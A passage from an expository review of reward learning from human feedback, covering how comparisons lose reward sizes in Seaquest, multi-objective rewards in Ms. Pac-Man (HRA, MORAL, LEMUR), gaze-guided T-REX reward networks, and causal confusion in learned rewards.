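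Events of intermediate value can help. If some clips contain an event worth 100 points, the network has to rank it above two shots and below the rescue, which tends to widen the gap between the rescue and the shots. But the size of that gap then depends on how many such events there are and how often they appear in the comparisons, rather than on the points. Learning separate rewards for shooting and rescues wouldn't avoid the problem, because the agent would still need to know how much a rescue is worth relative to a shot.

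### The true-score agent had compressed rewards too

It would be natural to read the gap between 500 and 12,400 as the cost of losing the sizes. But the true-score agent did not receive the full sizes either. Hester and colleagues describe its training in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). Earlier agents had clipped all rewards to at most 1, so that in Private Eye a reward of 25,000 counted no more than a reward of 10. Hester and colleagues instead replaced each reward r with

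sign(r) · log(1 + |r|).

This turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4. In the invented example, a shot becomes 3.0 and a rescue 5.7, provided the game gives all the points for the rescue in a single step. Ten shots are then worth 30, more than five times as much as the rescue. With the learned reward they are worth 3.3 times as much, so the agent trained on the "true" score would have an even stronger reason to keep shooting.

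If real rewards in Seaquest behave at all like this, losing the sizes of rewards cannot explain most of the gap. The missing game endings are a better explanation. An agent that surfaces for air can keep shooting for much longer in the same game, even if it ignores divers. Reward sizes may matter more for the remaining difference between 12,400 points and the expert's 74,374.

Discounting also lowers the value of rescues relative to shooting. In the example, a rescue takes 125 agent steps, so with γ = 0.99 its 300 points are worth only 85 at the start of the trip, while ten shots spread evenly over the same time are worth 107. An agent with a correct reward would therefore also shoot, unless it was already well on the way to completing a rescue.

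Some of the gap comes from other differences between the two experiments. Hester and colleagues reported the best stretch of 3 million steps in runs of 200 million, whereas Ibarz and colleagues reported the score after 50 million. Hester and colleagues also used each reward to update the value estimates of states up to ten steps earlier, while Ibarz and colleagues went back up to three steps.

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues used a different algorithm and no demonstrations. In Seaquest, their agent trained with synthetic labels eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the true score. The true-score agent's rewards were clipped, so it couldn't tell a rescue from a shot by the size of the reward. This fits the view that reward sizes matter, but game endings appear to have been removed for both agents, which could also explain their similar results.

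Christiano and colleagues came close to a direct test when they trained the reward network on the total score of each segment of play instead of on comparisons. In Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. But they had clipped the rewards here too, so the totals contained little information about the size of each reward. A proper test in Seaquest would use unclipped totals, once with the game endings and once without.

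### Hero

Ibarz and colleagues do not say why the learned reward did so much worse than the true score in Hero. Their agent still learned a good deal. Its 35,000 points matched the expert's worst game and exceeded 23,038, which Hester and colleagues list as the best earlier result for an agent trained on the true score without demonstrations. T-REX had scored zero in the same game. Ibarz and colleagues' agent needed the demonstrations, because more comparisons did not improve its score without them.

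Hero also mixes small and large rewards, but the creatures and walls that earn the small ones lie on the way to the miner. A network that undervalues the miner can still lead the agent to him, especially if a new level has new creatures and walls. In Seaquest, by contrast, the agent has to stop shooting in order to surface. This difference may explain why the agent lost less in Hero, though nobody has tested it.

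The network may also have ranked some pairs wrongly. In both Hero and Seaquest, its training loss was 50% to 100% above the lowest value that the share of ties would allow. Wrong reward sizes alone would not cause this, because a network that ranks every pair correctly can fit synthetic labels well.

However, some of the excess was unavoidable. The loss allows for random labels, so even a confident, correct prediction had a loss of 0.05. In a game where 10% of pairs are ties, this alone would keep the loss at least 67% above the theoretical minimum. Knowing the true share of ties in Hero would show how much of the excess is left to explain.

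Badly timed rewards, which may have caused the agent to get stuck in Montezuma's Revenge, are another possible cause of the failure in Hero, because new agents also exploited the frozen reward model there. A reward model could get the size of each reward right and still get the timing wrong.

### When mistakes reveal size

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' mistakes reveal the difference in reward between two clips, which is

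R_A − R_B = log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that the annotator prefers clip A. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, the difference is 1, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, the difference is 2.9. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other patterns of error would not reveal size.

The formula is also a poor way to measure large differences. Suppose annotators prefer a clip with one shot to an empty clip 73% of the time, so that a shot is worth 1. A rescue is then worth 15, and they should prefer the empty clip to the rescue about once in 3 million comparisons. 6,800 labels are far too few to estimate that rate. For mistakes about rescues to be common enough to count, say one in 20, a shot would have to be worth about 0.2. Annotators would then prefer the empty clip to the one with a shot 45% of the time, but people notice explosions much more reliably than that.

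Annotators often make mistakes that have nothing to do with the size of the reward, which is why the loss allows for random labels. If they mislabel 5% of pairs regardless of content, the formula gives the same reward difference, 2.9, between a shot and nothing as between a rescue and nothing.

When the synthetic labels are error-free, the network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards. The final gap therefore depends on how strongly training penalises large outputs and how often each kind of pair appears.

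According to Skalse and colleagues, error-free comparisons in some environments determine the reward of every possible step up to a positive scaling factor. In others, the comparisons fit any reward function that gives zero to the same steps and ranks all steps in the same order. Replacing 20 and 300 with 1 and 3 keeps the same zeros and the same order. If annotators could compare clips of every length in the invented game, their comparisons would rule out this replacement, because one rescue beats ten shots under the original rewards but not under the new ones.

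Longer clips don't help when the agent has to weigh up chances. Knox and colleagues give the example of an action that brings a reward half the time and a loss of 10 the other half. If a safe alternative brings 0, comparisons without errors show that winning is better than playing safe, which is better than losing. These comparisons are the same whether the win brings 5 or 50, but gambling is better on average only if the win brings more than 10. An annotator who judged by regret would prefer the better decision even when it turned out badly, so labels without errors could show whether to gamble.

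### Longer clips, ratings and strength of preference

In the invented example, clips of 125 steps would be long enough to compare ten shots with a rescue. Christiano and colleagues found that with longer clips, the network learned significantly more from each comparison but less from each frame. Annotators needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length their time grew in proportion to the clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which time grew proportionally.

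At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. With clips five times as long, they might take 45. The network would also have to identify which of 125 steps made a clip better. And since the agent in Seaquest never surfaced, none of its own clips would contain a rescue, however long they were. Clips of rescues would have to come from the demonstrations.

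Annotators can instead say how much better one clip is, for instance on a scale from "slightly" to "strongly". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that such graded comparisons outperformed simple choices in earlier work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from response times and agreement between annotators, assuming that people decide faster and agree more when the difference is large. These signals are noisy, since an annotator may answer slowly just because they are tired. The method therefore ranks comparisons by strength using only relative differences in the signal, and only where those differences can be trusted.

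Ranking the annotator's preferences by strength would improve the invented reward without fully correcting it. The preference for a rescue over two shots should be stronger than the preference for two shots over nothing, because the first is a difference of 260 points and the second only 40. With rewards of 1 for a shot and 3 for a rescue, the first difference is 1 and the second is 2. To satisfy the ranking, the network must raise the reward for a rescue above 4, but the agent needs it to be above 10. Raising it that far would take clips of intermediate worth, longer clips or a numerical measure of strength.

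Kaufmann reports that the method learns from fewer comparisons and handles noise better. The tests covered artificial preferences with simulated response times, language models with real annotator agreement, and control tasks that used simulated returns to measure preference strength. Kaufmann also introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation, which measures how well a model has learned the distances between outcomes, separately from their order. It would be useful in Seaquest, where a network can predict every label correctly and still mislead the agent.

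Ratings don't require comparisons, but they don't necessarily show the size of a reward either. On a five-point scale, the step from 1 to 2 may stand for 20 points and the step from 4 to 5 for 10,000. Ratings of whole games would help more, because a game's total already reflects how the player divided his time. Elahi and colleagues tested such ratings in an 8 × 8 grid where the agent had to collect three coins, avoid a dangerous square and then reach a goal. With four or six possible ratings, the agent learned to do this within 6,000 episodes, though random errors in the ratings slowed it down. But the researchers had specified which features the learning algorithm should consider, including whether the agent had collected each coin. In Seaquest, a network given only the screen would have to learn that divers matter.

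Using exact numbers instead of comparisons causes other problems. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In their simulated robot tasks, a network trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict.

### Several kinds of feedback together

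The Seaquest demonstrations contained information about the size of rewards. An expert who stops shooting to collect divers and surface with them shows that he considers the trip worth more than the shots he gives up. But the reward network of Ibarz and colleagues never learned from that choice.

The method in *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) could use it. It learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate formula for how each kind of feedback depends on the reward. The formula for demonstrations makes an action more likely the higher its value. If a demonstrator in the invented game regularly went for the divers, the method would raise the reward for rescues, because that behavior would be very unlikely if a rescue were worth only three shots.

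A stop, where a supervisor interrupts the agent, also depends on size. For each action, the method calculates how much value the agent lost by not taking the best one. It adds up these losses, giving less weight to older ones if the designer wishes, and sets the probability of a stop at the current step to

1 − exp(−λ · accumulated loss).

With λ = 0.1, an accumulated loss of 1 gives a probability of 10%, and a loss of 10 gives 63%. When the supervisor steps in is therefore evidence of how bad the play has been over a stretch much longer than a clip.

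Skalse and colleagues offer some theoretical support for mixing sources. If each of two kinds of data rules out rewards that the other allows, using both leaves fewer possible rewards than using either alone. They caution that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward. But in the invented game, error-free comparisons and demonstrations complement each other, since the comparisons show that both events are good and the demonstrations show which one is worth spending time on.

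Baur and colleagues tested their method with simulated feedback in three grid worlds and three simple control tasks (Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander). On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, combining all four types of feedback scored 100 in two of the grid worlds and was best or close to best in four of the six environments. Demonstrations alone beat the combination in LunarLander, scoring 115.7. Comparisons alone sometimes gave a high reward to intermediate states that the agent visited often, whereas ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the states around it.

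The combination had more feedback in total than any single type, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers held the total constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks. In the grid worlds, however, one informative type often did better than a mixture of all four.

The researchers also tested what happens when the method's assumptions about how people behave are wrong. In two of the grid worlds, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the errors affected comparisons, ratings or stops. When the demonstrator was less reliable than assumed, the combination kept only 38% of its performance in one world and 50% in the other. A Seaquest agent that relied on demonstrations to learn what a rescue is worth would face the same risk.

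## Ms. Pac-Man: one reward or several

The T-REX agent averaged only 550.7 points in Ms. Pac-Man, and Brown and colleagues cite the game's competing aims as one reason. If these aims cannot be balanced in a single number per step, the agent might do better with a separate reward for each aim.

### Splitting the score by object

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues split the reward in Ms. Pac-Man into a separate reward for each of the game's more than 150 dots, fruits and ghosts. A program written for the game first finds the position of each object, and their method, HRA, learns from those positions instead of the raw screen.

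For each location in the maze, HRA then learns how soon a player moving at random would get there, expressed as a number between 0 (never) and 1 (at once). At every step, for each possible action, it multiplies the number for each object's location by that object's weight and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The weight is 10 for a dot, 50 for an energy pill, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one.

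Suppose, with invented figures, that moving left gives 0.6 for the location of a dot and 0.01 for the location of a dangerous ghost. With weights of 10 for the dot and −1,000 for the ghost, the total is 6 − 10 = −4. Moving right gives 0.3 for another dot and 0.002 for the ghost, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent goes right.

The agent chooses its moves using values calculated for a player who moves at random. For such a player, the values of the parts add up exactly to the value of the whole. If each value were instead calculated for an agent heading straight for one particular object, the values would contradict one another, because an agent between two dots cannot go both ways at once. The random player's values also show which objects are near, which in a maze is often enough to choose a good move.

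Splitting the reward makes each learning problem much smaller. The value of a location depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, which have about 1,000 possible combinations, compared with about 10^77 for the positions of all the objects together. HRA learned close to 1,800 value functions and could store each one as a table, without a neural network.

The next table compares HRA with A3C, a standard algorithm that trains on several copies of a game at once. In the "random start" column, each game begins at a random point in a recorded human game.

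| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agents | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, given the screen | 2,168 | 626 |

HRA reached these scores after about 150 million frames, compared with 800 million for A3C. Another version memorised the actions that had cleared a level and reached 999,990 points, the most the counter can show. This version relied on every game starting the same way.

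Giving A3C the object positions made almost no difference, so they do not explain HRA's lead. But HRA also had the penalty for ghosts and two tailored exploration methods, which van Seijen and colleagues do not list for A3C. They made a cleaner comparison in a simpler game, where an agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. An agent with ten rewards, one per location, learned clearly better than an agent with the same network but a single reward.

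### The trade-off comes back as a weight

The game takes no points away when a ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man. An agent that learns the value of the whole score still learns to avoid ghosts, because losing a life reduces its future points. HRA cannot learn this, because its value for a dot ignores any ghost in the way. The researchers therefore added the penalty of 1,000 by hand to replace the information lost by splitting the reward.

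With this penalty, an early version of HRA quickly reached 10,000 points and then got worse because it could no longer finish levels. When only a few dots remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the values for eating dots. A single dot adds at most 10 to the total, so a ghost whose location has a value of only 0.01 cancels it. As the agent's values for ghosts improved, it kept away from them more and left the last dots uneaten.

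Van Seijen and colleagues solved this by rescaling the sum for all the edible objects to lie between 0 and 1, however many were left, and by reducing the ghost penalty to 10. The last dot then carries as much weight as a full board had before. The agent had every part of the reward from the start but played badly until they changed the relative weights.

HRA is therefore evidence that separate rewards help an agent learn to play. It does not show that those rewards could be inferred from human data, since the designers wrote down what each object was worth. T-REX's low score also need not be due to its use of a single reward, since PPO did far better with the game score, which is a single number too.

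### Aims that no single reward can express

Some aims do need a reward with more than one number. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and wrote that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as a preference for or against risk. They regarded methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, disputes this and argues for rewards with several components.

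Skalse and Abate (2024) settle part of the dispute in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* by proving that a single Markovian reward can express an aim made up of several rewards only if the aim is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

Suppose an agent collects one unit of either food or water at each of 100 steps, and its aim is to maximize the smaller of the two expected totals. Always choosing food brings 100 food and no water, so the smaller total is 0. Always choosing water is just as bad. Tossing a coin at each step brings 50 of each on average, which is the best result. If the agent instead receives a reward of a for each unit of food and b for each unit of water, the three policies earn 100a, 100b and 50a + 50b on average. The last figure is the average of the other two, so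 no choice of a and b can make it higher than both.

The obstacle is partly that the reward cannot depend on how much the agent has already collected. If it could, the agent could receive 1 whenever the smaller of the two amounts rose. It would then get 50 for alternating between food and water and nothing for collecting only one of them. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk is also easier to defend if the reward can depend on the past, because the agent can then receive a single reward at the end of a game, based on the total.

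The answer also depends on what it means for a reward to express an aim. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If it only has to make one chosen policy optimal, some reward will do so for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer the stricter standard because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies that agents do find. Atari agents usually fall short of the best policy too.

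None of this can explain why an agent fails to match an Atari score. The score is a single number, the total of the points for every dot, ghost and fruit eaten, so at least one reward expresses the aim perfectly. T-REX's demonstrations of Ms. Pac-Man were ranked by that score.

The argument is stronger when the annotators are human, because their aim may differ from the game's score. An annotator might want as many points as possible, provided that Ms. Pac-Man loses at most one life per game on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markovian reward can express an aim of this form, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the condition.

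A reward network may be unable to learn even the score if its input shows too little of the game. After an energy pill, the first ghost Ms. Pac-Man eats is worth 200 points, and the value doubles with each further ghost, up to 1,600. The network's input is only four frames, which cover about a quarter of a second. Unless those frames show how many ghosts she has already eaten, the network must give the same reward for a ghost worth 200 points as for one worth 1,600. A separate reward for ghosts would have the same problem if it used the same frames. As in Seaquest, comparisons would also provide little information about the size of the difference in points.

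### Inferring the weights when the rewards are known

Several methods try to learn what HRA's designers wrote by hand. The easiest case is when the separate rewards are known and only their weights are unknown. A player who repeatedly gives up three dots to catch a ghost shows that he values the ghost more than the dots, and each choice like this rules out some possible weights.

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) uses people's preferences to personalise a reward with several objectives. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses demonstrations to guide an agent with several rewards. The method also has to assign weights to each demonstration, because play that is excellent for one set of priorities can be poor for another.

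*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) trains a single agent for all possible weightings of the objectives. If a new task's weights are hidden, the agent infers them from the combined reward. The test domains include the video game Super Mario Bros., the closest any of these methods comes to Atari. But this method relies on rewards from the game, which reward learning is supposed to do without.

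### Learning the rewards from several experts

*MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) infers both the rewards and the weights. It learns one reward function from the demonstrations of each of several experts with different priorities, using the adversarial method that Tucker and colleagues had tried on Atari. It then learns the weights from a person's comparisons of pairs of recordings.

MORAL first treats all non-negative weights up to a certain size as equally likely. The agent trains with PPO on the average weighting, a person compares two recordings of its play, and the method updates the probability of each weighting with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose only two weightings are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they are equally likely. The first recording earns 3 on the first reward and 1 on the second, and the other recording earns 1 and 3. Under the weighting (0.8, 0.2), the totals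 are 2.6 and 1.4, so the person should prefer the first recording with a probability of 77%. Under (0.2, 0.8), that probability is 23%. If the person prefers the first recording, the probability of the weighting (0.8, 0.2) rises from 50% to 77%. To reduce the number of comparisons needed, MORAL looks for pairs that will rule out many weightings whichever recording the person prefers.

The researchers tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, six people are lost on a 6 × 6 grid, and the agent has 75 steps to rescue them and operate a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward covered the extinguisher, and the method used 50 synthetic demonstrations to learn a reward for rescuing people. A program compared recordings by the number of people rescued and broke ties by the time spent at the extinguisher.

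| | People rescued (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher (of 75) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| One learned reward | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

The single reward came from the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. Peschl and colleagues suggest that one network had to serve both aims and lost what it had learned about the fire as it learned to rescue more people. The difference cannot be due to the limits of a single reward, because a reward of 76 for each person rescued and 1 for each step at the extinguisher reproduces every comparison the program could make. This works because two recordings never differ by more than 75 steps.

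The two methods also started with different information. MORAL had the hand-written reward and the demonstrations, so it used its 25 comparisons only to balance two existing functions. The other method had to learn everything from comparisons, and the labels gave no information about the fire whenever two recordings differed in the number of people rescued.

In the other test, on a 16 × 16 grid, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and had to avoid stepping on vases. One set of demonstrations favoured helping and another favoured cleaning, but both avoided the vases. With 25 comparisons per run, MORAL closely matched most of the requested ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning. When the program instead chose recordings with more broken vases, an agent with only the two learned rewards still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no weighting of two rewards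 that both penalise breaking vases can favour breaking them.

The single learned reward did not account for broken vases in two of the three settings where Peschl and colleagues tested the methods. They suspect that recordings with few broken vases were too rare to appear in the comparisons. This is the coverage problem again, and MORAL avoided it because its demonstrations showed careful play from the start.

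Using MORAL in Ms. Pac-Man would require separate demonstrations from players with different aims, such as clearing dots and hunting ghosts. MORAL would then have to learn a reward from each set using the adversarial approach, whose basic version scored zero in Enduro. Peschl and colleagues avoided the difficulty of images by giving the network a separate grid for each type of object. They found that performance fell when they trained again on the learned rewards, a problem similar to the one with frozen reward models in Atari.

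### Asking about one aim at a time

Comparisons can also reveal separate rewards if the annotator knows which aim to judge. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) attach a set of weights to every comparison. The annotator might compare two clips of driving with all the weight on speed, then compare them again with all the weight on safety. The reward network outputs one number for each aim and is trained with the usual loss on their weighted sum. The agent learns a policy that takes the weights as input, so a user can change its priorities without retraining it.

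This method doesn't need to infer the weights, because each question includes them. But the annotator has to do a lot of work. In each round, a program compared 300 pairs of clips under ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a person would need four hours for one round. Judging a clip with 70% of the weight on speed and 30% on safety is also harder for a person than for a program.

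Mu and colleagues compared the method with the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards, on three small benchmarks, an energy-storage task and a simulated highway. In a grid where a submarine must weigh a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it, the learned and true rewards gave about equally good results. On the highway, the learned rewards gave better results. The labels came from the true rewards, so they couldn't have contained extra information about the goal, but the learned rewards may have been easier to train on.

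The method was worse at finding a good range of trade-offs in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent has to bring home gold or gems without being killed. Rewards there are nearly always zero. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was imprecise in rare cases, which would be a more serious problem in a game as large as Ms. Pac-Man.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps each annotator's answers separate. Each annotator has their own priorities and their own reward network. The agent first explores without any reward to collect varied clips for comparison. It then trains a set of policies, each weighting the annotators' rewards differently, while the networks continue to learn from new labels.

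In the main experiments, two programs with conflicting priorities acted as annotators for a moon lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. For the running robots, for example, one program preferred speed and the other preferred a slow gait that saves energy. An agent trained on a single reward network learned from all the labels made no progress. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the annotators' true rewards.

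Another comparison in the same paper complicates this apparently strong evidence against a single reward. Adikari and colleagues also learned a separate reward from each annotator and trained one agent on the average. That agent made no progress either, even though its rewards had never shared a network. Averaging the rewards of an annotator who likes speed and one who dislikes it largely cancels out their preferences, however accurately each reward was learned. The evaluation also gave each annotator the best policy in LEMUR's set, whereas the agents with an averaged reward or a shared network each had only one policy.

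In Ms. Pac-Man, the labels don't conflict in this way. A program generates them from the score, so more points always count as better, whether they come from dots or ghosts. Separate networks would be more useful with human annotators who disagree, for example about whether a chase is worth risking a life. Adikari and colleagues did test their method with human labels, acting as the annotators for one running robot. Each gave 200 labels in under half an hour, and the agent learned a gait between the two they had asked for.

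Peschl and colleagues, Mu and colleagues, and Adikari and colleagues do not test their methods on Atari games, so it is unknown whether separate rewards learned from screen images would be accurate enough for an agent to balance dots against ghosts.

### What comparisons reveal about the parts

An annotator's comparisons may not be enough to separate the aims without several experts or questions about one aim at a time. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what one can learn from a person who may also answer that two clips are incomparable. Ibarz and colleagues discarded such pairs, but Drago and colleagues treat the answer as information because it suggests that each clip is better in a different respect.

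The new model calculates how much better clip A is than clip B on each aim. The sum of these differences determines how likely the person is to prefer one clip, and their spread determines how likely the person is to call the clips incomparable. Suppose clip A is better by 3 at eating dots and worse by 3 at avoiding ghosts. The sum is zero, so the standard model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, just as it would for two identical clips. With plausible settings, the new model gives a 95% probability that the person calls them incomparable, which distinguishes this conflict between aims from a tie.

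Drago and colleagues prove that even unlimited answers of this kind reveal only the sum of the rewards and the overall pattern of conflict. With two aims, the method can recover the separate rewards, but not which one is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers.

For example, suppose clip A is better than clip B by 3 for dots and equal for ghosts and fruit. The differences are 3, 0 and 0, with a sum of 3 and an average of 1. Reflecting each difference around the average gives −1, 2 and 2. The sum and spread are the same, so the model predicts the same answers, but clip A is now worse for dots and better for ghosts and fruit. If every clip's rewards are reflected this way, no comparison can reveal the mistake.

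The mistake does not matter for matching the score in Ms. Pac-Man, which is the sum of the points for dots, ghosts and fruit. Drago and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for the learned sum is also best for the true one. The separate rewards matter only to someone who wants to change the balance later, for instance to take fewer risks with ghosts. If the annotator gives the aims unequal importance, the sum already includes those weights.

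Separate rewards could still make learning easier, as they did for HRA. To test this, one could train two reward networks on the same comparisons of Ms. Pac-Man clips. One network would have a single output, and the other would have separate outputs for dots, ghosts and fruit. An agent would then learn from each network, with the second agent learning a value for each output, as HRA does. A third agent, trained on the sum of the separate outputs, would show whether any improvement came from a better reward or from an easier learning problem.

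## Eye-tracking data and what the reward network looks at

A reward network can only learn from the parts of the screen it responds to, however many outputs it has. A network that ignored the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man could not learn to reward avoiding them. Researchers have therefore recorded where human players look and trained reward networks to respond to the same places. This improved T-REX in most of the Atari games tested, but it did not solve the problems of navigation in Montezuma's Revenge and Hero or of competing aims in Ms. Pac-Man.

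### Turning gaze into a loss

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) recorded the eye movements of four amateur players during 117 hours of play in 20 Atari games. The set includes four of the five difficult games, but not Private Eye. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players had time to look at everything they needed. They played very well, averaging 38,715 points in 15-minute sessions of Montezuma's Revenge.

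*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Short and colleagues, 2020) used these recordings to add a coverage-based gaze loss to T-REX's reward network. Blurring each point where a player looked produces a heat map of the screen. A separate network learns to predict these maps, and its prediction for each frame is a map g whose values add up to 1.

The loss compares g with a map of the reward network's own response. The network's last image-processing layer outputs 16 grids of 7 × 7 numbers. Saran and colleagues combine them into one grid, make its values positive with a sum of 1, and enlarge it to the size of the heat map. Calling the result f′, the loss is

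Σ g_ij log[(g_ij + ε) / (f′_ij + ε)],

summed over all positions (i, j) on the screen. The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. In words, the network pays a penalty wherever people looked and it responded too little, and the penalty grows with the share of gaze at that place.

If players look only at one quarter of the screen, a network that spreads its response evenly over the whole screen has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. The loss is 0.69 if half of the response falls in that quarter, and 4.6 if only 1% does. Saran and colleagues wanted to leave the network free to respond to other places, because players can keep track of things without looking at them. But the values of f′ must add up to 1, so any response elsewhere raises the loss.

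During training, the reward network minimises (1 − α) times the usual ranking loss plus α times the gaze loss for both clips. The agent that later trains on the learned reward needs no gaze data.

The gaze loss can guide where the network responds, but it doesn't indicate whether the object there is good or bad. A player looks at a skull to avoid it and at a key to take it, so the network still has to learn the difference from the rankings. The guidance is also coarse, because each cell of the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to about 12 × 12 pixels of the 84 × 84 image, and a key and the ladder beside it may share a cell.

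### Scores with and without gaze

Saran and colleagues trained T-REX on 30 or 300 minutes of play per game. With both amounts, adding the gaze loss raised the score in 15 of the 20 games, including four where plain T-REX scored zero. The next table shows the four difficult games, with the human averages from the 15-minute sessions.

| Game | T-REX, 30 min | With gaze, 30 min | T-REX, 300 min | With gaze, 300 min | Human average |
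|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38,715 |
| Hero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 60,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 967.0 | 577.3 | 314.0 | 527.3 | 28,031 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 759.3 | 0 | 729.3 | 52,774 |

Hero counts as one of the four games whose average score rose from zero with 300 minutes of data. Its average of 2.5 and the reported error are consistent with one game of 75 points and 29 games of zero. Plain T-REX had also averaged 2.5 in Hero when Brown and colleagues used rankings by crowd workers. In Freeway, another of the four, the average rose to 0.07, or two points in 30 games.

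Gaze data does improve T-REX's score in Seaquest, but only back to its earlier level. Brown and colleagues' agent had scored 747.3 without gaze after learning from much weaker play. Plain T-REX may have failed here because its thirty minutes of data contain only two recordings, both by skilled players, and one ranking between them, so the network gets few examples of the poor play a new agent starts with. The score with gaze is 1.4% of the human average. It varies little from game to game (the standard deviation is about 69 points), which would fit an agent that shoots until its air runs out.

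In Ms. Pac-Man, adding gaze data to T-REX lowered the score with 30 minutes of data and raised it with 300 minutes, but both scores with gaze were below plain T-REX's score with 30 minutes. Saran and colleagues show a scene in which people look at two places but the network responds to only one of them. A player choosing between avoiding a ghost and eating a row of dots needs to see both.

The gaze data helped with imitation in Montezuma's Revenge, despite T-REX's zeros there. When an agent copied the players' actions directly from 15 minutes of play, adding the gaze loss raised its score from 100 to 1,200. With 300 minutes, the score rose from 490 to 1,720, although a larger network without gaze reached 1,480. An imitator learns the route from the recordings, whereas T-REX's agent has to find it by trial and error, so gaze could have improved the learned reward without affecting the score.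 This explanation is less convincing for Hero, where PPO finds points easily when trained on the true score. The imitator with gaze scored 19,023 in Hero using 15 minutes of data.

### An average improvement of 390%

Saran and colleagues report that gaze improved T-REX's scores by an average of 390% with 30 minutes of data. They divide each game's change in score by the score without gaze, so a very low starting score can produce a very large percentage. In Frostbite, the average score rose from 1 to 36.67, an improvement of 3,567%, but neither agent could play the game, in which people average 31,732.

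Frostbite contributes 57% of the summed percentage improvement used to calculate the average. Without it, the mean improvement falls to about 177%. The median over the 12 games with a nonzero old score is about 97%. Games that stayed at zero count as a 0% improvement, but the four that rose from zero are left out because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The average therefore includes Frostbite's gain of 36 points but not Seaquest's gain of 759. Saran and colleagues note that these omissions make the average an underestimate.

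They also tried nine values of α, from 0.001 to 0.9. If they picked the value by the game score, T-REX with gaze had nine chances to do well, compared with one for plain T-REX. The improvement in Breakout, from 46 points to 387, is too large to dismiss for this reason, but smaller gains might disappear in a fairer comparison.

Later work on gaze has mostly turned to other problems. According to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), *GazeReward* (2025) feeds predictions of people's eye movements over the text into a reward model for language-model answers. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) uses gaze in Seaquest to imitate a player rather than to learn a reward.

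### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

Gaze may help by preventing causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that merely accompanies success in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody notices the error until the coin is somewhere else.

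Saran and colleagues tested this explanation by printing the player's previous action on the screen. Players tend to repeat actions, so an imitator can predict much of what they do from the printed text without learning to play. Scores fell by an average of 47.8% for ordinary imitators and 34.0% for imitators trained with the gaze loss. But in Montezuma's Revenge the score with gaze fell from 1,200 to zero, and in Seaquest gaze no longer made any difference. The test covered only imitation, so it doesn't show whether gaze protects a learned reward.

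Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem directly in reward networks, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. A program compared recordings by their true reward, and the network learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

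| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

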